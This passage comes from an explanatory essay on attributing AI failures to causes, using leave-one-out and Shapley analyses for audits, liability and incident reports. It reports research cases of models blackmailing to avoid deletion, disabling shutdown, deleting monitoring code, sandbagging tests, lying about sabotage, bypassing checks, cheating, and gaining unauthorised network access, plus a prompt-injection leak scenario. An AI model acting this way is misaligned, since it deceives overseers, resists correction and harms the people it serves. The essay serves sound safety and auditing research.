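| Team with a safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Team with both | 0.318 | 0.120 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. That figure comes from a statistical adjustment, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that made teams test their programs and changed nothing else. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

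The comparison between ways of organising the team is stronger, because the researchers changed the organisation directly. A safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification from the manager. It seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable way to match a single agent. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when they focused on safety.

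Looking for a decisive error in the ordinary team would be misleading. Suppose any one of the eight coders could have prevented the harm by testing and fixing the program. The failure then required all eight omissions, and none is obviously the earliest one to blame. Each coder may also have done exactly what the manager asked. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since agents that go beyond their instructions can cause harm too.

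An auditor can treat the team's organisation as a factor by running the task again with a safety lead and comparing the results. Appointing a lead also makes later failures easier to attribute, because checking the whole program becomes one agent's job and the auditor can see from the log whether that agent did it.

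## Finding out why a model took a harmful action

Suppose an AI company catches one of its coding agents deleting the code that monitors it. Rerunning the agent may reveal which step mattered, but the company also needs to know why the agent took that step. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post that uses this example, calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew it was acting against the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising.

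The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found benign explanations. In one, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. They stopped once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. An auditor therefore can't infer bad intent from a bad action alone. Working out whether an action came from bad intent or a benign cause is called *model incrimination* or *model forensics*.

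The factors are now either parts of the situation, such as a sentence in the prompt, or motives inside the model. The post uses "motive" loosely, for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. An auditor can't simply delete a motive as they could a sentence, so the best they can usually do is edit the situation so that the motive has nothing to act on, and infer its effect from the result.

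### Reading the reasoning, then editing the situation

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, describe a protocol with three steps.

1. Read many runs, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and list possible motives.
2. Edit the prompt or the environment in a way that should change the behaviour under one hypothesis but not under another, then run the model many times.
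3. Check the result with other methods that have different weaknesses.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model, so the protocol uses it to suggest hypotheses and then tests them with experiments. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper, applies this approach in six test environments. Because nobody knows the true motive, the paper uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

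In one environment, the model Kimi K2.5 has to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. It finds a legal review in the company's documents that reveals the main client uses the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding a warning to the email. When the researchers replaced the review with harmless text, it never did. They then made smaller edits one at a time.

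| Edit | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Remove the human-rights content | 35% |
| Remove the sentence saying the workflow is automated | 51% |
| State that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Add an assessment that the company's operations are legal | 56% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| State that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |

Ethical concern about the surveillance has the largest effect, though the model's own justifications would have suggested a different reason. When it had to explain its changes to the email, it cited protecting investors in 100% of the whistleblowing runs, legal compliance in 97%, and ethics in only 84%.

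The country played a part, although moving the company to Sweden has little effect in the table. Singh and colleagues removed the ethical and legal triggers, then varied the country together with a sentence saying the company had described its client vaguely to investors.

| | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the vague description kept | 18% | 13% |
| Sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

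The rate starts at 18%. Moving the company to another country lowers it by 5 points and removing the sentence raises it by 1, but doing both lowers it by 15. The two factors are largely redundant. The Shapley shares of the 15-point drop are 10.5 points for the country and 4.5 for the sentence, though differences of a few points could be due to chance.

A second environment shows the opposite pattern. The model DeepSeek R1 takes a maths test and finds a note in which a "previous instance" of itself writes that it swapped in very easy questions so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate was 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. When the previous instance had made the swap for fun, R1 answered no in 1 of 86 runs.

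Changing either the source of the note or the reason for the swap removes most of R1's deception, so most of it depended on both. The two drops are 39.5 and 45.7 points, which add up to far more than the 46.9 points to be explained. Singh and colleagues tentatively conclude that R1 deceived mainly to be consistent with its earlier self, and not out of ethical concern. Their other experiments give this some support. For example, the rate fell to 33.0% when they repeatedly rejected sentences about the previous instance as R1 wrote its reasoning, and made it write others. But their conclusion better explains why R1 differs from other models, since changing the source cut R1's rate by a factor of six and other models' rates by a factor of two at most. In R1's own deception, the reason for the swap mattered at least as much as the source.

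### One deleted instruction

Blackmail is probably the best-known example of dangerous behaviour in a test. Researchers had models act as agents in a simulated setting. The models learned that somebody planned to delete them, and some threatened the people involved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Hopman and colleagues, who found that deleting one line from the prompt reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. The line told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The post includes this result among its ten benign explanations, and says it suggests that harmless-looking parts of a prompt can push a model towards drastic action.

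That much seems right. It is tempting to go further and infer that the model is more or less innocent:

1. Deleting the instruction reduces blackmail from 86% to 18%.
2. So the instruction accounts for most of the blackmail.
3. Whatever the instruction accounts for, the model's own disposition does not.
4. So most of the blackmail is no evidence of a bad disposition.

Step 1 is a measurement. Step 2 is true if "accounts for" refers to the leave-one-out effect, which is 68 of the 86 points, and if the edit changed nothing else that matters. Edits often change something else. In another of Singh and colleagues' environments, a model had to guess a secret number and often cheated by opening the file that contained it. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a test lowered cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden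 trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the formality of the test may have raised cheating by more than the 20-point difference.

The argument fails at step 3, which assumes that the instruction and the disposition each account for a share of the blackmail, so that a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. Leave-one-out effects are not shares of a fixed total. The argument also lacks a comparison with an otherwise identical model without the disposition. Both of the last two columns are compatible with the measured figures.

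| Blackmail rate | Claude Opus 4.1, measured | Model without the disposition, if the disposition is irrelevant | Model without the disposition, if it is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 86% | 86% | 0% |
| Without the instruction | 18% | 18% | 0% |

If the disposition is necessary, removing it would lower the rate by 86 points, more than removing the instruction does. Against a baseline with neither, the Shapley shares would be 52 points for the disposition and 34 for the instruction. Similarly, an official who takes every bribe offered is still responsible for doing so, even though there would be no corruption without the offers.

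The closest practical substitute for the missing model is a different model given the same prompt. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. If those tests still contained the instruction, the instruction is not enough on its own to make a model blackmail people. This evidence is weak because a newer model differs from Opus 4.1 in many ways and may recognise a famous test.

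Another problem with step 4 is that the model still blackmails people in 18% of runs without any line about pursuing its goals, which would be alarming in any real job. A company can still use the edit to judge when to expect the behaviour. If real users rarely write such instructions, the rate in practice should be closer to 18% than to 86%, at least in situations that otherwise resemble the test.

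The reverse mistake is to rule out a motive because removing it changes nothing. Suppose the coding agent deleted the monitoring code both to speed up the program and to avoid being watched, and either motive would have been enough. An auditor tells the agent that the company will switch off monitoring anyway, and the agent still deletes the code. This doesn't show that the agent didn't mind being watched, because it would delete the code for speed alone. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should remove the speed motive, for example by making the monitoring code so fast that deleting it wouldn't noticeably speed up the program, and see whether the agent still deletes it.

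The same caution applies to the finding, which the post attributes to Macar and colleagues, that sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. The model probably didn't need to write such sentences to blackmail anyone. But the finding doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive that the model never put into words, or one that contributed to the blackmail even though something else would have led to it anyway.

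### A dispute over sandbagging

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test. In the environment that Singh and colleagues studied, a model takes an arithmetic test and finds a document saying that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a high score or a low one, so its sandbagging may not have been self-preservation, even though it looks like it.

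The researchers therefore tried to make the user's intent clear without telling the model not to underperform. One version deleted an opening line about seeing whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer, and marked the part about consequences as meant only for developers. The other moved the consequences into a list of changes, with a comment that the model was not supposed to see them, though they still applied. Sandbagging fell to 4.2% for R1 and to 0% for o3. When the researchers instead just added a sentence explaining that the aim was to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still sandbagged 34.9% of the time, because it often acknowledged the sentence and then found reasons to disregard it.

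*Why Did My Model Do That?* concluded that these results suggested sandbagging in both models was "fully explained" by ambiguous instructions. In the comments, Bronson, who had worked on an earlier study of o3's sandbagging, strongly disagreed about o3. He argued that if o3 were confused, other consequences of a high score should confuse it too. Yet o3 didn't sandbag when the document said that a high score would make it lose points or lead to a change in European regulation.

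One of the authors objected that changing the consequence also removes a source of confusion, because only a consequence about deployment clashes with an opening line about deployment. The author asked for the same comparison without that line, and Bronson posted it, with a sample of 200 for each condition. With a minimal prompt that didn't mention deployment, o3's accuracy was still 10.6 percentage points lower under the original consequences. Under the unrelated consequences, the gap was not statistically significant for any of the prompts, and it was exactly zero in all but one case. The author agreed that this answered the objection.

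They still disagreed about what the edits had shown. Bronson called the original inference "somewhat of a misuse of counterfactual ablations". He was willing to bet that some combination of edits would make almost any misbehaviour disappear, and somebody could then say the model had only been confused. If a company caught a model sandbagging in real use, he wouldn't find such edits reassuring at all. The author answered that nobody had searched for an edit that worked. The team had designed both edits to target confusion in R1, then applied them unchanged to o3.

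That is a good defence against the charge of searching, but it doesn't justify "fully explained". Clarifying the user's intent is a removal test for confusion, and changing the consequences is one for the wish to be deployed. The table shows the results we would expect if each edit removed only what it was meant to.

| What makes the model sandbag | After clarifying the user's intent | After changing the consequences |
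|---|---|---|
| Confusion alone is enough | stops | continues |
| Wanting deployment alone is enough | continues | stops |
| Either is enough | continues | continues |
| Both are necessary | stops | stops |

o3 stopped sandbagging in both experiments, which fits only the last row. This is far from proof, because the experiments used somewhat different documents and a confused model might assume, without being told, that its developers want it deployed. But clarifying the intent could not have distinguished the first row from the last, however cleanly the researchers did it.

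The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Bronson claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging, however little, came from wanting to be deployed, while the author wanted strong evidence that this was what drove it. The author eventually called the "fully explained" sentence an oversight, remained confident about R1, and accepted that the o3 result could mislead readers. The researchers had investigated o3 less thoroughly than R1, whose full reasoning they could read.

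### What the model knew

Even dividing credit perfectly between the prompt and the model's motives wouldn't settle whether an action was misalignment, because the definition of misalignment depends on what the model knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case that tests for this directly. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic error check to some code and then save a file, but the check blocked the save because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work.

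If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. Changing the amount of a factor is more informative than deleting it, because a confounding side effect is less likely to produce the same smooth pattern. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when the researchers described the situation and asked what to do, but it never did.

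To find out whether the model knew the user would object, the researchers let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would reveal it. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after cheating. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. They put little weight on the second conclusion because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or known it had done wrong without wanting to hide it.

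Asking the model doesn't settle why it acted either. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the number-guessing task, it said about 80% of the time that opening the file was a legitimate solution. When Singh and colleagues asked it about the same behaviour in the third person, it never called it legitimate. The model could evidently recognise the cheating as illegitimate, but that doesn't tell us what it thought it was doing at the time.

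### Thousands of small investigations

Investigations like these take a lot of work. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that automates a simpler kind. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, samples 30 new responses after each, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

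In one example, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than its first input, then adds its second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also triggered the error, while neutral ones such as `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. The investigator concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

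Karvonen and colleagues don't treat even convincing explanations of this kind as ground truth, because a language model wrote them and many probably contain errors or omit important causes. The effect of an edit doesn't depend on the investigator's judgement, and anyone with access to the model can measure it again. They therefore turned the edits into test questions of the form "would this edit change the behaviour?" The answer is yes if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved it by at most 15. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason.

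These labels reliably answer the marginal question, but a factor can get a "no" because other factors are redundant with it. In the funding email example, moving the company to Sweden would have received a "no" when the full set of documents was present.

The researchers used the questions to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders list the active features, activation oracles use a trained model to answer questions about the activations, and natural-language autoencoders use one to describe them in words. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated whether an edit would change the behaviour, with one of the tools or with none. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from three companies. Another model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools,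 but they still didn't improve the predictions.

The tools sometimes helped. For the random-number function, one tool's output described Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the cause or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

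This matters for the safety reports that companies publish with new models. In their post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a claim from one of Anthropic's reports, that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. That condition is a marginal claim, and reading activations gives limited evidence for it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

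The result may not hold for other tools or behaviours. The tools could only read activations, because patching or steering would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor had to predict. Methods that trace a network's weights or circuits might do better. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without making the edit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Most importantly, anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need a tool to predict the result. The tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, for example when an auditor suspects that a model behaved well only because it silently recognised a test. The study can't check those cases, but the tools' failure on easier ones is reason to doubt that they would work there.

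Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer the same questions about their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the models were using private knowledge of their own workings.

Clean edits are harder to make in long agent runs than in single conversations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines agents that browse websites and sometimes try to use a button or link that isn't there. To see whether an agent would invent an option, the researchers deleted the valid one it had chosen. The agent invented one in only 38% of cases, and within one step the run had diverged from the original. Corrupting the list of available options sometimes had no effect, because the option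 the agent chose also appeared in its record of earlier steps.

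## Which question each kind of audit needs answered

An auditor should choose between the marginal and total questions based on how the answer will be used. An engineer choosing a repair and a court dividing a loss may both ask why the same system failed, but the right number for one can badly mislead the other.

### One leak with three factors

Suppose a company's support agent emails a customer's records to a stranger. Investigators find three things wrong.

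- **P:** the stranger's message contained an *injected instruction*, text planted to make the model do something its operator doesn't want.
- **D:** the company had fine-tuned its model on a batch of permissive examples, in which an assistant shares records too freely.
- **R:** the reviewer, a second copy of the model that checks outgoing emails, was missing because somebody had switched it off.

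The investigators rebuild the system with every combination of the three and run each version many times. The baseline has an ordinary message, a model trained without the batch, and a reviewer that is switched on.

| Factors present | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| Any combination without P | 0 |
| P alone | 0.1 |
| P and D | 0.4 |
| P and R | 0.4 |
| P, D and R | 0.4 |

A simple explanation fits these figures. A working reviewer stops three out of four leaks, but two things disabled the company's reviewer. It is a copy of the same model, so the permissive batch had already made it useless when somebody switched it off. D and R are therefore redundant, and P is necessary.

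The leave-one-out effects are 0.4 for P and 0 for both D and R. The Shapley shares are 0.3 for P and 0.05 each for D and R. D gets credit in only one of the six orders, when it is added after P and before R. Its credit in that order is 0.3, so its average over all six is 0.05.

Both lists add up to 0.4, the whole gap. The leave-one-out effects do so by coincidence, but an auditor who checks only the total would accept them, even though they attribute none of the gap to D or R.

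### Choosing a repair

An engineer needs the marginal answer, for sets of factors as well as single ones. For any set $S$ of faults that the company could repair together, the useful number is

$$L_S=f(\text{all factors})-f(\text{all factors except those in }S).$$

The table compares the true leak rate after each repair with the rate somebody would predict by subtracting single-factor scores from 0.4.

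| Repair | Predicted from leave-one-out effects | Predicted from Shapley shares | True leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the instruction | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Retrain without the batch | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Switch the reviewer back on | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Retrain and switch the reviewer on | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The leave-one-out effects correctly predict what each repair achieves alone, but they entirely miss the value of the last repair. The shares are wrong in every row. They predict a small improvement from retraining alone, which achieves nothing, and only a third of the improvement that the two repairs achieve together.

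No filter catches every injected instruction, so blocking them is an incomplete repair, even if it looks like the obvious choice. With a filter that stops nine attacks in ten, the leak rate per attack would still be 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Making the other two repairs as well would lower it to 0.01. An engineer who ruled out D and R because of their zeros would therefore have four times as many leaks as with all three repairs.

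With twenty suspected faults there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing every set soon takes too many runs to be practical. Addition tests find redundant faults with fewer runs. In this case, the auditor would keep the attack message, because nothing leaks without it, and repair both D and R. Bringing back either one alone would then raise the leak rate from 0.1 to 0.4.

A measured effect of zero also needs a margin of error. With 100 runs of each version, the difference between two leak rates near 0.4 is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. Telling 0.40 from 0.35 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 750 runs of each version, while a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 is easy to detect.

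### Judging whether a safeguard carries weight

Now suppose the reviewer is on and a manager asks whether it is worth its running costs. The auditor switches it off in the current system, and the leak rate stays at 0.4. The auditor should tell the manager that the reviewer is doing nothing against this attack. Scrapping it would still be a mistake, because in a model trained without the batch the same reviewer cuts the leak rate from 0.4 to 0.1. The Shapley share of 0.05 describes neither situation, since the reviewer changes the rate by either 0 or 0.3 in every version of the system that faces the attack.

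The company may well have tested the reviewer before the fine-tuning and correctly recorded that it stopped three-quarters of leaks. That figure was no longer true after the fine-tuning, even though nobody had changed the reviewer. A claim that a safeguard works should therefore name the model version it applies to, and the company should repeat the test whenever it changes something the safeguard shares with the system it checks.

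Zero effect can also mean that a safeguard works but has a backup, such as a separate email filter that stops the same leaks. To tell a backed-up safeguard from a useless one, the auditor has to remove the safeguard once with its backups on and once with them off. With two safeguards, this means testing four versions of the system, preferably in a simulation where a leak does no harm.

### Dividing a loss

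Liability is different because the shares have to add up to the total loss. Suppose the leaks cost 400,000 dollars, in proportion to the leak rate. An attacker planted the instruction, an outside firm supplied the training batch, and a contractor switched off the reviewer. The Shapley shares are 300,000 dollars for the attacker and 50,000 each for the other two. Under leave-one-out effects, the attacker would owe everything and the other two nothing, although a working reviewer would have kept the loss to 100,000 dollars.

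Usually nobody can find the attacker. The parties might then agree that attacks are a normal hazard of the business and put the injected instruction into the baseline. The gap to explain is then 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4, and D and R have shares of 0.15 each. Each firm owes 150,000 dollars, three times as much as before, and the remaining 100,000 is a loss that would have occurred even if the system had been run properly.

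No further experiment could show which baseline is fair. The parties should agree on one before they see the figures, because afterwards each will know which baseline favors it. They may also decide not to divide the loss, since courts sometimes hold each of several sufficient causes responsible for the whole harm.

Paying data owners raises the same problem, and it also requires deciding what counts as one factor. If two owners supply the same valuable document, each has a Shapley share of one half. But if one of them registers nine copies as separate documents, there are ten interchangeable factors, and that owner collects nine-tenths of the money. A contract should therefore group duplicates before dividing the money.

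A developer deciding whether to renew one owner's licence also needs the marginal answer. The developer would lose nothing by dropping one of the two owners, even though that owner had earned half the payment.

### Telling a person why they were refused

Applicants who are refused credit usually want to know what would have to change for them to be approved. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, instead requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for the refusal. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published by Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history with examples such as a short residence in the area or a recent change of job.

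The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how a lender with a scoring system may pick those reasons. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. The most recent amendments to the commentary took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

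The two methods are two baselines, and they can give different reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 70.

| | Income | Credit history | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 32 | 10 | 72 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 50 | 12 | 94 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 12 | 20 | 2 | 34 |

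Because the scorecard adds up points, each shortfall is both a leave-one-out effect and a complete share of the gap. The main reason for the refusal is income under the first baseline and credit history under the second, and the lender may use either baseline.

The applicant needs ten more points, from any source. They can't learn this from either method, and the CFPB doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so the lender can list "length of residence" in a notice without saying that it was too short. The comparison with people who just passed is more useful to the applicant because it shows roughly what an acceptable application looks like.

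The commentary is stricter about which decision the reasons must explain. If a lender scores an application and a person then rejects it on judgement, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an automatic rule refused the applicant, for example because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor. If two automatic rules would each have refused the applicant, they need to hear about both, or they will fix one problem and be refused again.

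These two methods are easy to apply to scorecards. When factors interact, as in many machine-learning models, there are no separate points to compare with an average, so the lender has to find another method whose results are substantially similar to those of one of the two. For Loan 4, the refused application at the start, the applicant could not tell from importance weights of one half each whether changing one fact would be enough. The lender can solve this by adding a sentence such as "either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough".

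Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects them. They can demand a clear account of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Asking about the system's role treats the whole system as one factor. If a human official would have refused the person anyway, removing the system would not change the outcome, but the system may still have played a large part in the actual refusal. The main elements are closer to a list of the biggest contributors. The article does not expressly require an explanation of what would have led to a different decision, so someone who wants to apply again may need more than its wording guarantees.

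### Reporting a serious incident

A duty to report an incident usually depends on causation, which is different from both a leave-one-out effect and a share. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning about the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system led to indirectly.

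Suppose the leak is serious enough to meet the reporting threshold, and one company provides the support agent and another the reviewer. Each checks whether repairing its own product would have lowered the leak rate. Each finds a rate of 0.4 with or without the repair, concludes its product had no link to the leak, and files nothing. Both applied the but-for test to redundant faults. Given the injected instruction, either fault alone was enough to raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.4, so both companies should report.

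Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it to alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Removal tests alter the system, so the provider should run them on copies.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls on its signatories to do a root-cause analysis that covers the factors that contributed to the harmful outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Somebody who took "root cause" to mean a single cause and worked from leave-one-out effects would name only the injected instruction. For the leak, a good answer would be that nothing leaks without the instruction, that a working reviewer would have cut the leak rate to 0.1, and that either of two faults was enough to disable the reviewer.

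Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They were also running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

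*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms that includes a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which the company called the incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This wording implies that the more the misconfiguration explains, the less the models' goals can. The misconfiguration was necessary for these four incidents, since the models could not have reached real systems without it, but a better-behaved model might also have avoided them.

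Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions. This is close to a natural removal test for the accidental connection, because similar behaviour occurred without it. The test can't rule out the missing safeguards as a cause, because they were off in both cases.

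In the same post, Anthropic blames a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This account of several factors acting together fits the evidence much better than the letter's did, but we can't tell from it alone which repairs would be enough.

The incident report should also describe how the company looked for other cases. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A later scan covered about 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as severe. If many of the original 141,000 runs had internet access, access was far from sufficient for an incident.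 We can't calculate the incident rate without knowing how many did.

### Judging whether a hazard is fully explained

Before a company closes an investigation, somebody has to decide whether the known factors account for everything that happened. This is a total question, and the answer needs a term for what is left over:

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{baseline rate}+\sum_i\phi_i+\text{remainder}.$$

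In the rebuilt system, the leak rate is 0.4 and the baseline rate is 0. The shares add up to 0.4, so they account for the full difference. But suppose the company's logs show that the original system leaked in half of all such attacks. The shares then leave 0.1 of the original leak rate unexplained, and the investigators should look for something the rebuilt system lacks, such as a stored memory or an extra tool.

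Leave-one-out effects would give a false remainder if attacks were part of the baseline. Each of the two factors in the increase from 0.1 to 0.4 would then have an effect of 0, so the whole 0.3 would look unexplained even though two known faults produced it. Jointly necessary factors cause the opposite error, which can hide a missing cause.

A remainder of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a factor that never varies can't receive a share. The model's tendency to obey a stranger's email was the same in all eight versions of the system. Suppose the investigators add that tendency as a fourth factor and find that a model without it never leaks. A leak then requires both the instruction and the tendency, and their Shapley shares are 0.175 each, with 0.025 each for D and R. The instruction's share has fallen from 0.3, although it does the same thing as before.

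The phrase "fully explained" should always come with a list of factors. For example, the claim about o3's sandbagging rested only on edits to the instructions.

### METR's review of a risk report

Auditors cannot rerun a catastrophe, so audits of the largest risks depend much more on argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Its main claims include that severe, pervasive misalignment would very likely have been noticed, that harm from several other kinds of misalignment would probably be mitigated, and that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight.

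The risk could be low because of the models' limited capability, the safeguards around them, or the training meant to align them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

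The pressing decision is whether to build and use stronger models. Those models would lack the protection that limited capability provides, so the company needs to know what the risk would be without it, even though "mainly" sounds like it refers to a share.

The two answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose limited capability cuts harm to 1% of what it would otherwise be, safeguards and alignment training each cut it by half, and the three work independently. Together they reduce harm to 0.25% of what it would be with no protection.

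| | Limited capability | Safeguards | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm remaining if we remove this protection | 25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Shapley share of the reduction, in percentage points | 57.75 | 21 | 21 |

Once the models become capable enough, a quarter of the harm gets through, a hundred times as much as before. The shares could still reassure a reader that the company has substantial protection in reserve, because they assign 42 of the 99.75 points to safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues seem to have focused on the right thing, because they warn that progress removes the protection that now prevents most of the harm.

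Real protections are unlikely to be independent. Monitoring and alignment tests both look for signs of bad behaviour, and a model with strong covert capabilities might hide those signs from both. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its argument's limitations. In the example, if a more capable model could evade the safeguards completely, half of the harm would get through instead of a quarter. The company might also lose its evidence that alignment training was stopping the other half. METR (2026) raised a related concern in an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment assessment.

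Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their view of what keeps the risk low is therefore a judgement about what would happen if those factors were removed, which nobody tested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

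A removal test is feasible for part of this. Skilled people could play a misaligned model more capable than the current one and try to get past the monitoring. This would show how much the safeguards achieve without the added protection of limited capability, but it would provide little evidence about alignment training.

METR also assessed the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research dangerously, this time with much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold concerns how soon the level of risk might change, not how high it is now.

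"Marginal risk" has another meaning in this debate. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, given that other developers exist. The marginal figure measures how much the risk would change if Anthropic alone stopped. It is a poor measure of how dangerous the models are, because if three developers' models were each enough to cause the same catastrophe, every developer could truthfully report zero marginal risk.

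### What an audit report should state

An auditor can prevent most of these misreadings by naming the output that each attribution score explains, then stating five things next to the score. For the leak, the output is the fraction of runs in which the agent emails the records to the stranger.

| Item | Entry for the leak |
|---|---|
| Factors | The injected instruction, the permissive training batch and the missing reviewer. The underlying model and its tools stayed the same throughout. |
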